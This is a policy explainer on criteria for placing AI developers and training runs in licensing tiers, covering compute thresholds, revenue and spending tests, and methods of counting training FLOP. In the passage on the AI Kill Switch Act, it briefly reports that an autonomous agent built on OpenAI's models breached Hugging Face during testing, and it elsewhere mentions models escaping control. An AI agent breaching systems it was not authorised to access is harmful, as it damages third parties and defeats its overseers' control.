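# Criteria for Assigning AI Developers and Training Runs to Licensing Tiers

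## What a licensing tier decides and which dividing lines exist today

A licensing tier is a class of AI developers, models or training runs that carry the same legal duties. Tiers appear in proposals for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, under which a public authority would impose light duties on most developers and heavy duties on a few. The rule for assigning tiers therefore determines much of what such a regime does in practice.

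A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds data to a network of numerical parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them a little at a time until the network performs well. The measure of a run's size is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Current laws use two figures, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^18 operations per second would need about 116 days to reach 10^25 and a little over three years to reach 10^26.

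The developer is whoever trains the model, usually a company. Definitions differ in some details. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, counts a firm as a developer once it has started a large enough training run, before any finished model exists.

A licence is an authority's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The authority can refuse, attach conditions to, suspend or revoke it. Banks and nuclear operators need such licences. AI has no international licensing regime. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create one, some with compute thresholds, but no group of states has adopted any of them. Evidence about how to sort developers therefore comes from national and regional laws, bills, and developers' own proposals.

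Licensing tiers let an authority match a developer's duties to the risk its models pose. A single set of duties would be either too heavy for a university group with a small translation model or too light for a firm whose model might help someone build a biological weapon. Skilled reviewers are also scarce. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, concedes in its proposed framework for governments that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Sending the few who exist to every developer would waste most of their time. Tiers do have drawbacks, since developers can dispute their placement or trim a training run to stay under a threshold.

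The FRONTIER Act is a fair example of what a developer's tier decides. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill as introduced, every frontier developer would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer would also publish and follow a risk framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly outside audit. A "very large" developer would do all of this and retain an independent verification organisation that could access its unredacted records at any time.

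### The two classification errors

A classifier can over-classify, putting a harmless actor in too high a tier, or under-classify, putting a dangerous actor in too low a tier. "Harmless" here means not posing a risk of catastrophe, since that is the risk frontier laws target. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A firm whose model discriminates against job applicants could therefore count as harmless in this sense, though it does harm that falls to other laws.

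Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes over-classification as a compliance tax, in which developers pay for audits and reports on models that pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. She adds that it blurs the line between an exceptional regime and ordinary regulation. Over-classification can also grow under an unchanged rule as more models cross the threshold. She reports that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and it would be surprising if all 200 were dangerous in the sense the laws intend. But the number of models covered does not by itself show that a rule is too broad, because if 200 models can each help with a biological weapon, a rule that covers all of them is working.

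A law's definitions can cause under-classification. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order the most powerful AI systems slowed or shut down. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so on that reading the bill would probably not cover it.

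Moving a dividing line between tiers reduces one kind of misclassification but increases the other. A higher compute threshold, for example, exempts some harmless developers from stricter requirements, but also some dangerous ones. Only a better measure can reduce both errors at once. Over-classified developers know the burden they bear and have every reason to complain, while under-classified developers have no reason to speak up and the people exposed to the risk usually cannot see it. A regime that adjusts its dividing lines in response to complaints will therefore tend to cover too few developers over time.

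The FRONTIER Act is somewhat lopsided in this way. It requires the responsible official to set thresholds that include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude those whose activities do not, which covers both errors. But the official could only raise the thresholds, so regulation could fix over-classification, while fixing under-classification by lowering a threshold would take another act of Congress.

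### The lines in December 2026

Only some of today's dividing lines are law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model above its line poses "systemic risk" unless the developer shows otherwise, and this status gives the developer extra duties. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement powers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the March 2026 amendment gave New York the same revenue line as California.

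| Instrument | Status | Compute line | Further line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | None for the presumption; the Commission can also designate a model | EU Artificial Intelligence Act |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 FLOP | Stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Maldonado |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Morrison Foerster |
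| Illinois SB 315 | Law | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Maldonado |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, in committee and under revision | 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, "large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending; "very large": $5 billion and $10 billion | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal, June 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Covered only with AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Anthropic |

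These lines can place the same company in different tiers. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earned $100 million last year and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, the EU would presume that its model poses systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois would treat the company as a frontier developer but exempt it from their stricter duties because its revenue is too low. Because of its research spending, the FRONTIER Act would classify it as large and Anthropic's framework would cover it in full. If the company had stopped training at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the three state laws and the federal bill would not have applied, but the EU law and Anthropic's framework still would have.

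New York changed the basis for its upper tier from compute to revenue before the law took effect. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 with a memorandum that criticised "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The change removed developers with enormous training costs but few customers from the upper tier.

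The federal bill is the least settled row of the table. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Trahan, a Democrat, has since begun to rework it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. She released a new summary on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change matters for three other rows. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, a clause aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The revised version would let stricter state laws survive. If the bill has not passed when the current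 Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and must be reintroduced.

### Transparency laws and licences

None of the laws or bills in the table requires a developer to hold a licence. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the three state laws require risk frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and protect whistleblowers. The EU requires more, including risk mitigation and cybersecurity. Its AI Office can order a recall or impose a fine, but a developer does not need the office's permission to begin training.

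The FRONTIER Act would license the verification organisations that assess the largest developers. Its power over the developers themselves is an emergency one, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. The bill lets a developer proceed until the government makes its case for stopping it, whereas a licence would require the developer to make its own case first.

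The existing lines are good evidence of how to sort developers and training runs into tiers, but poor evidence of how licensing would work. A firm placed in too high a tier under a transparency law has to write unnecessary reports. Under a licensing law, the same mistake could delay a training run for months, giving the firm far more reason to contest its classification or design its training runs to avoid it. Developers' behaviour under the California and EU laws may therefore understate how hard they would try to contest or avoid a licensing threshold.

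US proposals for real permission systems are at an early stage. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill, would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and a smaller one to get it from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would need approval before release. The framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes, so it separates large companies from small ones but leaves unclear which companies need a charter at all. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a compute threshold instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above the threshold would have to submit their models for government testing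 before putting them on the market.

### A three-tier scheme for examples

No licensing regime is available to draw on, so the examples here use an invented one with three tiers. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

- Tier 1: the developer notifies the authority of what it is training or has trained, and keeps that information up to date. It needs no permission.
- Tier 2: the developer must hold a licence and submit to regular outside audits. The licence covers its training runs generally, so it need not ask about each one.
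- Tier 3: the developer must obtain the authority's approval before each training run starts.

A developer below Tier 1 has no duties to the authority. Notification has a counterpart in the EU, where developers report models that reach the compute threshold, and outside audits have one in the FRONTIER Act. Nothing in the table corresponds to the Tier 2 licence or to Tier 3 approval. The scheme defines duties but not yet the thresholds for each tier, which a classifier has to determine.

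### The questions a classifier must answer

There are five, and they have an order, since each answer limits the next.

1. What does the tier attach to: the training run, the model or the firm? California uses two of these. A model's training compute makes its developer a frontier developer, and the firm's revenue then decides whether the stricter duties apply.
2. Which measures decide the tier? Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so every line in the table rests on a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the risk. Anthropic allows that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.
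3. Who applies the measures? The developer can classify itself, or the authority can do it; the EU combines notification by developers with designation by the Commission.
4. What appeal does the developer have, and what happens in the meantime? In the EU the extra duties stay in force while the Commission considers a rebuttal. In Tier 3 of the invented scheme the same principle would keep the training run waiting.
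5. How long does the answer hold? The FRONTIER Act would recalculate a developer's size on the first day of every month. Jayapal's charters would come up for reapproval every ten years, a long time in this field: when the Biden administration first wrote 10^26 FLOP into an executive order, in 2023, no model on the market had reached it.

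## Deciding whether to classify the training run, the model or the firm

An authority can assign a tier to a training run, the resulting model, or the firm that trains it. These options differ mainly in when the authority can classify them. A developer has to plan its chips, electricity and computation in advance, so an authority can classify a run before it starts. It cannot classify a model by its abilities until there is a model to test. A firm exists before, during and after any run, so an authority can classify it at any time and keep the classification current.

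The timing of a duty largely determines whether it belongs to the training run, the model or the firm. Advance approval belongs to the run, because once there is a model to classify, it is too late for the authority to refuse the training. Conditions on release belong to the model, since they depend on its test results. Security, staff vetting and internal governance belong to the firm, which has one board and usually one set of safeguards however many models it trains.

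A regime can use more than one unit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026 that uses all three. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model, independent testing that the government could act on to block an unsafe model, and outside evaluators embedded in the company with "employee-like access". The FRONTIER Act puts most of its duties on the firm, but its emergency orders restrict a particular model. Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes these orders as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

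### Where runs and models are awkward units

Large training runs have been fairly easy to anticipate. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives two reasons, both about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Pretraining at the frontier needs scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. Regulators can also use "scaling laws", formulas fitted to past runs that relate a run's size to the model's performance, to predict roughly what a planned run will produce. But this works only while scale is the main source of new ability. If most of a developer's gains come from later stages of training, or from software built around the model, an authority that has approved a planned pretraining run knows much less about what the final system will be able to do.

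Classifying models raises a different problem, which is deciding what counts as a separate model. Two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning of the same base model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that such models often, but not always, behave alike, and that applying the same requirements to each may be impractical. It suggests regulating developers or "model families" instead.

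The FRONTIER Act has this problem too. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a model with a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how the model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include releasing the weights and adding a feature. The bill leaves the question of when an assessment is necessary to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria.

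### The case for regulating firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a frontier law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. They mainly criticize model-based triggers, which bring a law's duties into force based on a property of a model, usually its training compute. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover, as he mentions in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

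Ball and Ramakrishnan's leading example is o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it used more computation to answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A count of training compute does not include inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. Yet by their estimate, inference compute and the reasoning techniques that use it were adding about as much to frontier ability as training was.

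Scaffolding, the software and tools that developers build around models, adds to the problems with a model trigger. A developer can run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and nobody has shown that the result is safer than a single large model above the threshold. Risks can also come from combining different models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Assessing either model alone would miss what the two could do together.

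Some of the risks they describe don't involve any feature of a model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. They therefore compare AI developers with banks rather than drug companies. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky.

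They also expect the firms at the frontier to change more slowly than the models, which would let legislators without technical training keep the rule up to date. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending matters for licensing because it covers a well-funded newcomer before its first large run.

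The argument for regulating firms is stronger on what duties a law should impose than on what should trigger them. A law that regulates only models will miss theft, sabotage and dangerous combinations. But a law can use a model to decide which firms it covers and then regulate everything those firms do. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss this hybrid and allow that it could be a sensible intermediate step. Spending is also only a proxy, because it shows that a firm is trying to build powerful systems but not whether it has succeeded or whether somebody else has done it more cheaply.

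### The small developer with a dangerous model

A firm test can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Suppose a company with 40 employees spends $30 million a year and uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that gives real help in making a pathogen. A $1 billion spending test would not cover this company, but neither would any compute threshold now in law, so the example is a reason to test what models can do rather than to prefer compute over spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan resist making duties depend on such tests, partly because developers would have a reason not to look for bad results if finding them brought new duties.

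A test based on the firm's total spending works less well than a compute threshold for companies in the middle of the spending range. Suppose a company spends $400 million a year, including $150 million on a single training run that exceeds 10^26 FLOP. It would be a frontier developer under California's threshold but would fall below the $1 billion spending test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that even if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, the leading firms will still pose risks of their own and need special rules. That seems right, but it justifies the firm test only as one part of a regime. They admit they have no "very good answer" about the developers that the firm test leaves out.

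A licensing regime therefore needs a way to license a firm because of its training run or model, even if the firm is too small to meet the firm test. The invented three-tier scheme already does this for runs. A developer whose run needs Tier 3 approval must also hold a Tier 2 licence, whatever its size.

### The FRONTIER Act's definitions

The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, is a hybrid of this kind. The bill as introduced, which Trahan's revision may change, has these definitions:

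- A "frontier developer" is an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $50 million and incurred at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures, both over the preceding 36 months.
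- A "very large frontier developer" meets the same two conditions at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in expenditures.

The first definition covers a firm that has only begun training, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the compute threshold. A developer halfway through its first such run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), avoids this problem by including a model "undergoing training intended to use" that much compute.

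The spending and revenue conditions are broad. AI-related development expenditures include the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating any AI, so a firm with a frontier model and a driverless-car programme would count its spending on both. Gross revenues include sales unrelated to AI. Anthropic's framework counts only "AI-derived" revenue, which is more relevant but harder to audit. For example, a search company that adds a model to its search engine would have to decide how much of its advertising income to attribute to the model.

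The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted to spare small firms, but only its two upper tiers have a spending condition. A firm of any size enters the lowest tier by starting a large enough training run. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Rep. Scott Franklin praises the bill for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments", which is true only of the upper tiers.

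### A laboratory with no revenue

A hypothetical laboratory has spent $2 billion a year of investors' money on AI research for three years. It has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and sells nothing.

California's SB 53 treats the laboratory as a frontier developer but not a large one, because it has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act classifies it the same way. The laboratory's spending of $6 billion over 36 months is six times what the Act's "large" tier requires, but it fails the tier's revenue condition. Anthropic's test covers it because research spending alone is enough.

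If a rule covers only firms that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, a firm with too little revenue is exempt no matter how much it spends. Under a rule that requires only one of the two, meeting either threshold is enough for the firm to be covered. Requiring both also makes the rule easier to avoid, because a developer can stay exempt by keeping just one figure low, for instance by delaying sales.

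Other proposals divide in the same way. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the prior year. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate in 2026, also reserved its heaviest duties for developers with $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). ARI also sets two requirements that must both be met, but they are compute and spending on training. Because it leaves out revenue, its test covers the laboratory.

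| Test | Conditions | Does it reach the laboratory? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, stricter duties | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million yearly revenue | No | Maldonado |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | 10^26 FLOP and, over 36 months, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending | No | US House of Representatives |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million training cost and $500 million earned from the system | No | Broadband Breakfast |
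| Utah HB 286, heaviest duties | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million yearly revenue | No | Broadband Breakfast |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP and either more than $500 million AI revenue or more than $1 billion research spending, yearly | Yes | Anthropic |
| ARI's blueprint | 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year | Yes, if $100 million of its budget went on training | ARI |
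| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | More than $1 billion research spending, last year or planned this year | Yes | Ball and Ramakrishnan |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would have very few duties. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A developer must report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which the bill defines as making it available to a third party, so a laboratory that uses its model only internally would never have to file that report. None of the "large" tier's duties would apply either, including the duty to send the government a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

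The gap in the federal bill is narrow, because revenue of $50 million over 36 months is about $17 million a year, which one modest contract could supply. SB 53's gap is much wider, since a firm that spends $2 billion a year and earns $400 million still falls outside the stricter duties. The case for a revenue condition is that revenue shows that people are using a model and that its developer can afford to comply. For catastrophic risk, though, a spending test that works without revenue looks better, because a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year can afford an audit, and its model can be stolen or escape control before it has any customers.

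### Affiliates, joint ventures and state laboratories

The FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates. If the no-revenue laboratory had belonged to an advertising company with $100 billion in yearly sales, instead of being independent, the Act would have counted those sales. The same clause stops a firm from avoiding the $1 billion threshold by dividing $1.2 billion of research spending among four subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be easy to spot among so few firms, and they note that courts and regulators already have tools against it, such as the common-control tests in banking regulation.

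Read literally, however, the bill's definition of an affiliate leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly. The definition covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled by another in that way, or shares a controller with another in that way. A court might well reject the literal reading, but billions of dollars in revenue could depend on the answer, and adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt. The bill also doesn't define "control".

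That omission matters most for joint ventures. Suppose two technology companies each own half of a laboratory, and neither can direct it alone. On an ordinary reading, neither controls it, so the authority would count only the laboratory's own revenue. If the laboratory supplies its models free to its owners, it would have no revenue to count, even though the owners may earn billions from the models. A rule could instead count the revenue of every owner above a set share, such as 25 per cent. The bill would require privately held large developers to disclose anyone who owns 5 per cent or more, but only after the authority has classified them as large.

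Firms can also share a run without forming a company. Suppose three unrelated firms each supply a third of the compute for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and each has spent $600 million on AI over 36 months. The model is above the compute threshold, but the bill leaves unclear whether a firm that supplied only part of the compute has "trained" it. Even if all three have, none counts as large, whereas a single firm with their combined spending of $1.8 billion would have met the spending condition. Assigning the tier to the run avoids this problem because the authority looks at the total compute. The authority would still need somebody to hold responsible. The safest rule would make all the participants jointly responsible, so that they could not name a company with no assets as the sole applicant.

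A revenue test would usually miss state laboratories because they are funded from government budgets rather than sales. A spending test can miss them too. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", and a laboratory that uses a government's computing cluster free of charge may pay very little. The AI Kill Switch Act handles this case better because it values training compute at US cloud prices, whatever the developer paid.

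A national law can leave government laboratories to be controlled by other rules, and the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. An international regime could hardly give every member the same exemption, since each would worry about the others' state laboratories. Classifying the training run makes it easier to cover these laboratories, because a compute threshold applies to a ministry in the same way as to a company.

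## Calculating the compute used in a training run

A developer estimates the total number of operations in a training run from either the design of the model or the chips that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the EU AI Act on them.

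### From the model's architecture

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" costs two operations per parameter. Training adds a "backward pass", which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about four more. The total is therefore:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

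One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

That model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. A sparse model, usually called a mixture of experts, sends each token through only a few of its many groups of parameters. The idle groups do no arithmetic, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. A model with 49 billion active parameters performs 2.94 × 10^11 operations per training token and reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens.

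The guidelines could be clearer about which parameters to count for a sparse model. They give the formula for "some dense" models and define its first term as the total number of parameters. A developer of a sparse model has to use the guidelines' more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass and so implies counting only the active parameters.

The formula also omits the compute used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text. The omitted compute is small for short texts and grows with text length.

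### From the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Utilisation, the share of peak performance that chips achieve, is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation. The Commission puts the H100's peak at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

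- Speed of the cluster: 20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- Duration: 60 days ≈ 5.2 million seconds
- Training compute: about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This cluster would pass 10^25 on the fifteenth day and reach 10^26 after about 146 days. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

A developer knows exactly how many chips it used and for how many days, so most of the error comes from utilisation. The same run comes to 3.1 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and 5.1 × 10^25 at 50%, which the Commission assumes in its own examples. Using the wrong peak speed can also cause errors. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit peak could report half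 the true figure.

Recomputation, by contrast, can lead to an overestimate. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. Neither the Commission nor the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, counts this repeated work. Repeating a whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight, so using a utilisation figure that includes the repeats would overstate training compute by a third.

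The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture method more precise and often preferable, but finds the hardware method useful for a first assessment of which models need a careful count.

### What counts as training compute

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, asked policymakers to define more clearly how to calculate FLOP. The guidelines now do much of this for the EU. Their general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions that may change as the technology does.

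| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Recomputation is left out |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes | A separate one-third rule applies to other firms that modify the model |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Training a separate reward model is left out |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is publicly accessible | Includes samples the developer throws away |
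| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No | |
| Failed and exploratory runs | No | Only if nothing but the lessons carries over |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | Only if purely diagnostic |
| Inference for users | No, on an ordinary reading | The Act's recital refers to work "prior to deployment" |

Synthetic data is training material written by a model. Under the EU's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The Biden administration's executive order did not count synthetic data. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model. If synthetic data added the same percentage to a model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25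 FLOP under the EU's rule and 9 × 10^24 FLOP under the executive order.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but they include any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, since the attempts are privately generated data on which the model trains. The guidelines are less clear about the compute used to run a reward model, the separate model that often does the scoring, because the exception covers only training it.

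Compute used in a failed run counts toward the total if it produced any parameters that the developer carries into the final model. If a run fails on day 40 and the developer restarts from a copy saved on day 35, the total includes the first 35 days but not the last five, which contributed nothing to the final model. The Frontier Model Forum likewise excludes discarded branches.

The exception for distillation is harder to defend. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger teacher, which can pass on much of the teacher's ability for a small fraction of the compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The teacher's training contributes to what the student can do, so the exception conflicts with the Commission's general rule. It also lets a developer lower its compute total by moving work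 from the final model to its teachers.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of its V4-Pro model in April 2026 and the official version in August, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. V4-Pro is a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives both numbers used in the architecture method, 49 billion active parameters per token and 33 trillion pretraining tokens. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 3% below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, a gap that training on roughly one trillion more tokens would have closed.

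| What the sum includes | Training compute | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, active parameters | 9.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| The same, plus post-training at a fifth of pretraining | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pretraining, total parameters (a mistake) | 3.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose once its training compute reaches 10^23 operations, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. The EU's systemic-risk rule and Anthropic's framework both use a threshold of 10^25. V4-Pro would reach the American threshold of 10^26 only if someone wrongly used its total parameters in the formula.

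The total is so close to the 10^25 threshold that minor items matter. Rounding in the two published numbers could bring it to 9.95 × 10^24 at most, still below the threshold. But the total leaves out the compute used for attention, and the model is built to handle texts of a million tokens. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers ignore details that together change the total by less than 5%, but here 5% is more than the gap.

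Post-training matters more, because anything over 3 × 10^23 FLOP would take V4-Pro past 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining. The same share here would bring V4-Pro's total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. However, DeepSeek trained V4 in a way that fits the distillation exception. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilling them all into a single model. Read literally, the exception would let DeepSeek leave out the specialists' training and count only the last stage. Without a figure for that stage, an outsider cannot tell whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold.

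Any training between the preview and the official August version counts toward the same total, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle.

### Estimating before the run starts

A regime that requires approval before training has to rely on a forecast of compute. The EU already requires developers to estimate the total training compute before the large pretraining run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing its method. If not, the developer must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold.

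Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Five trillion of those tokens will be synthetic, the best third of 15 trillion generated by a model of the same size. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter for each token, rather than the six used in training. The developer also plans to use a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining.

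- Pretraining: 6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 8.8 × 10^24
- Synthetic data: 2 × 49 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10^24
- Post-training: about 0.9 × 10^24
- Total: about 1.1 × 10^25

If the developer had counted only pretraining, this run would have fallen below the compute threshold. The developer should also estimate compute from the number of chips and days it has booked. If that estimate is much higher than the first, the first probably left out some of the planned work.

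Post-training compute is the least certain part of the total, since a developer may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not have kept growing that fast for long, but it is no longer safe to assume by default that post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining.

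Developers could also share the forecast outside a licensing regime. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that they tell the public or trusted partners, such as their home governments, the expected compute, start and end dates, and capabilities. The dates are nearly as useful for checking as the compute, because an authority can use them to work out which months of chip and electricity records to request.

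### When the error range straddles a threshold

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The planned run above, estimated at 1.1 × 10^25, could therefore fall between about 8 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. Any estimate from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 has a range that includes the threshold.

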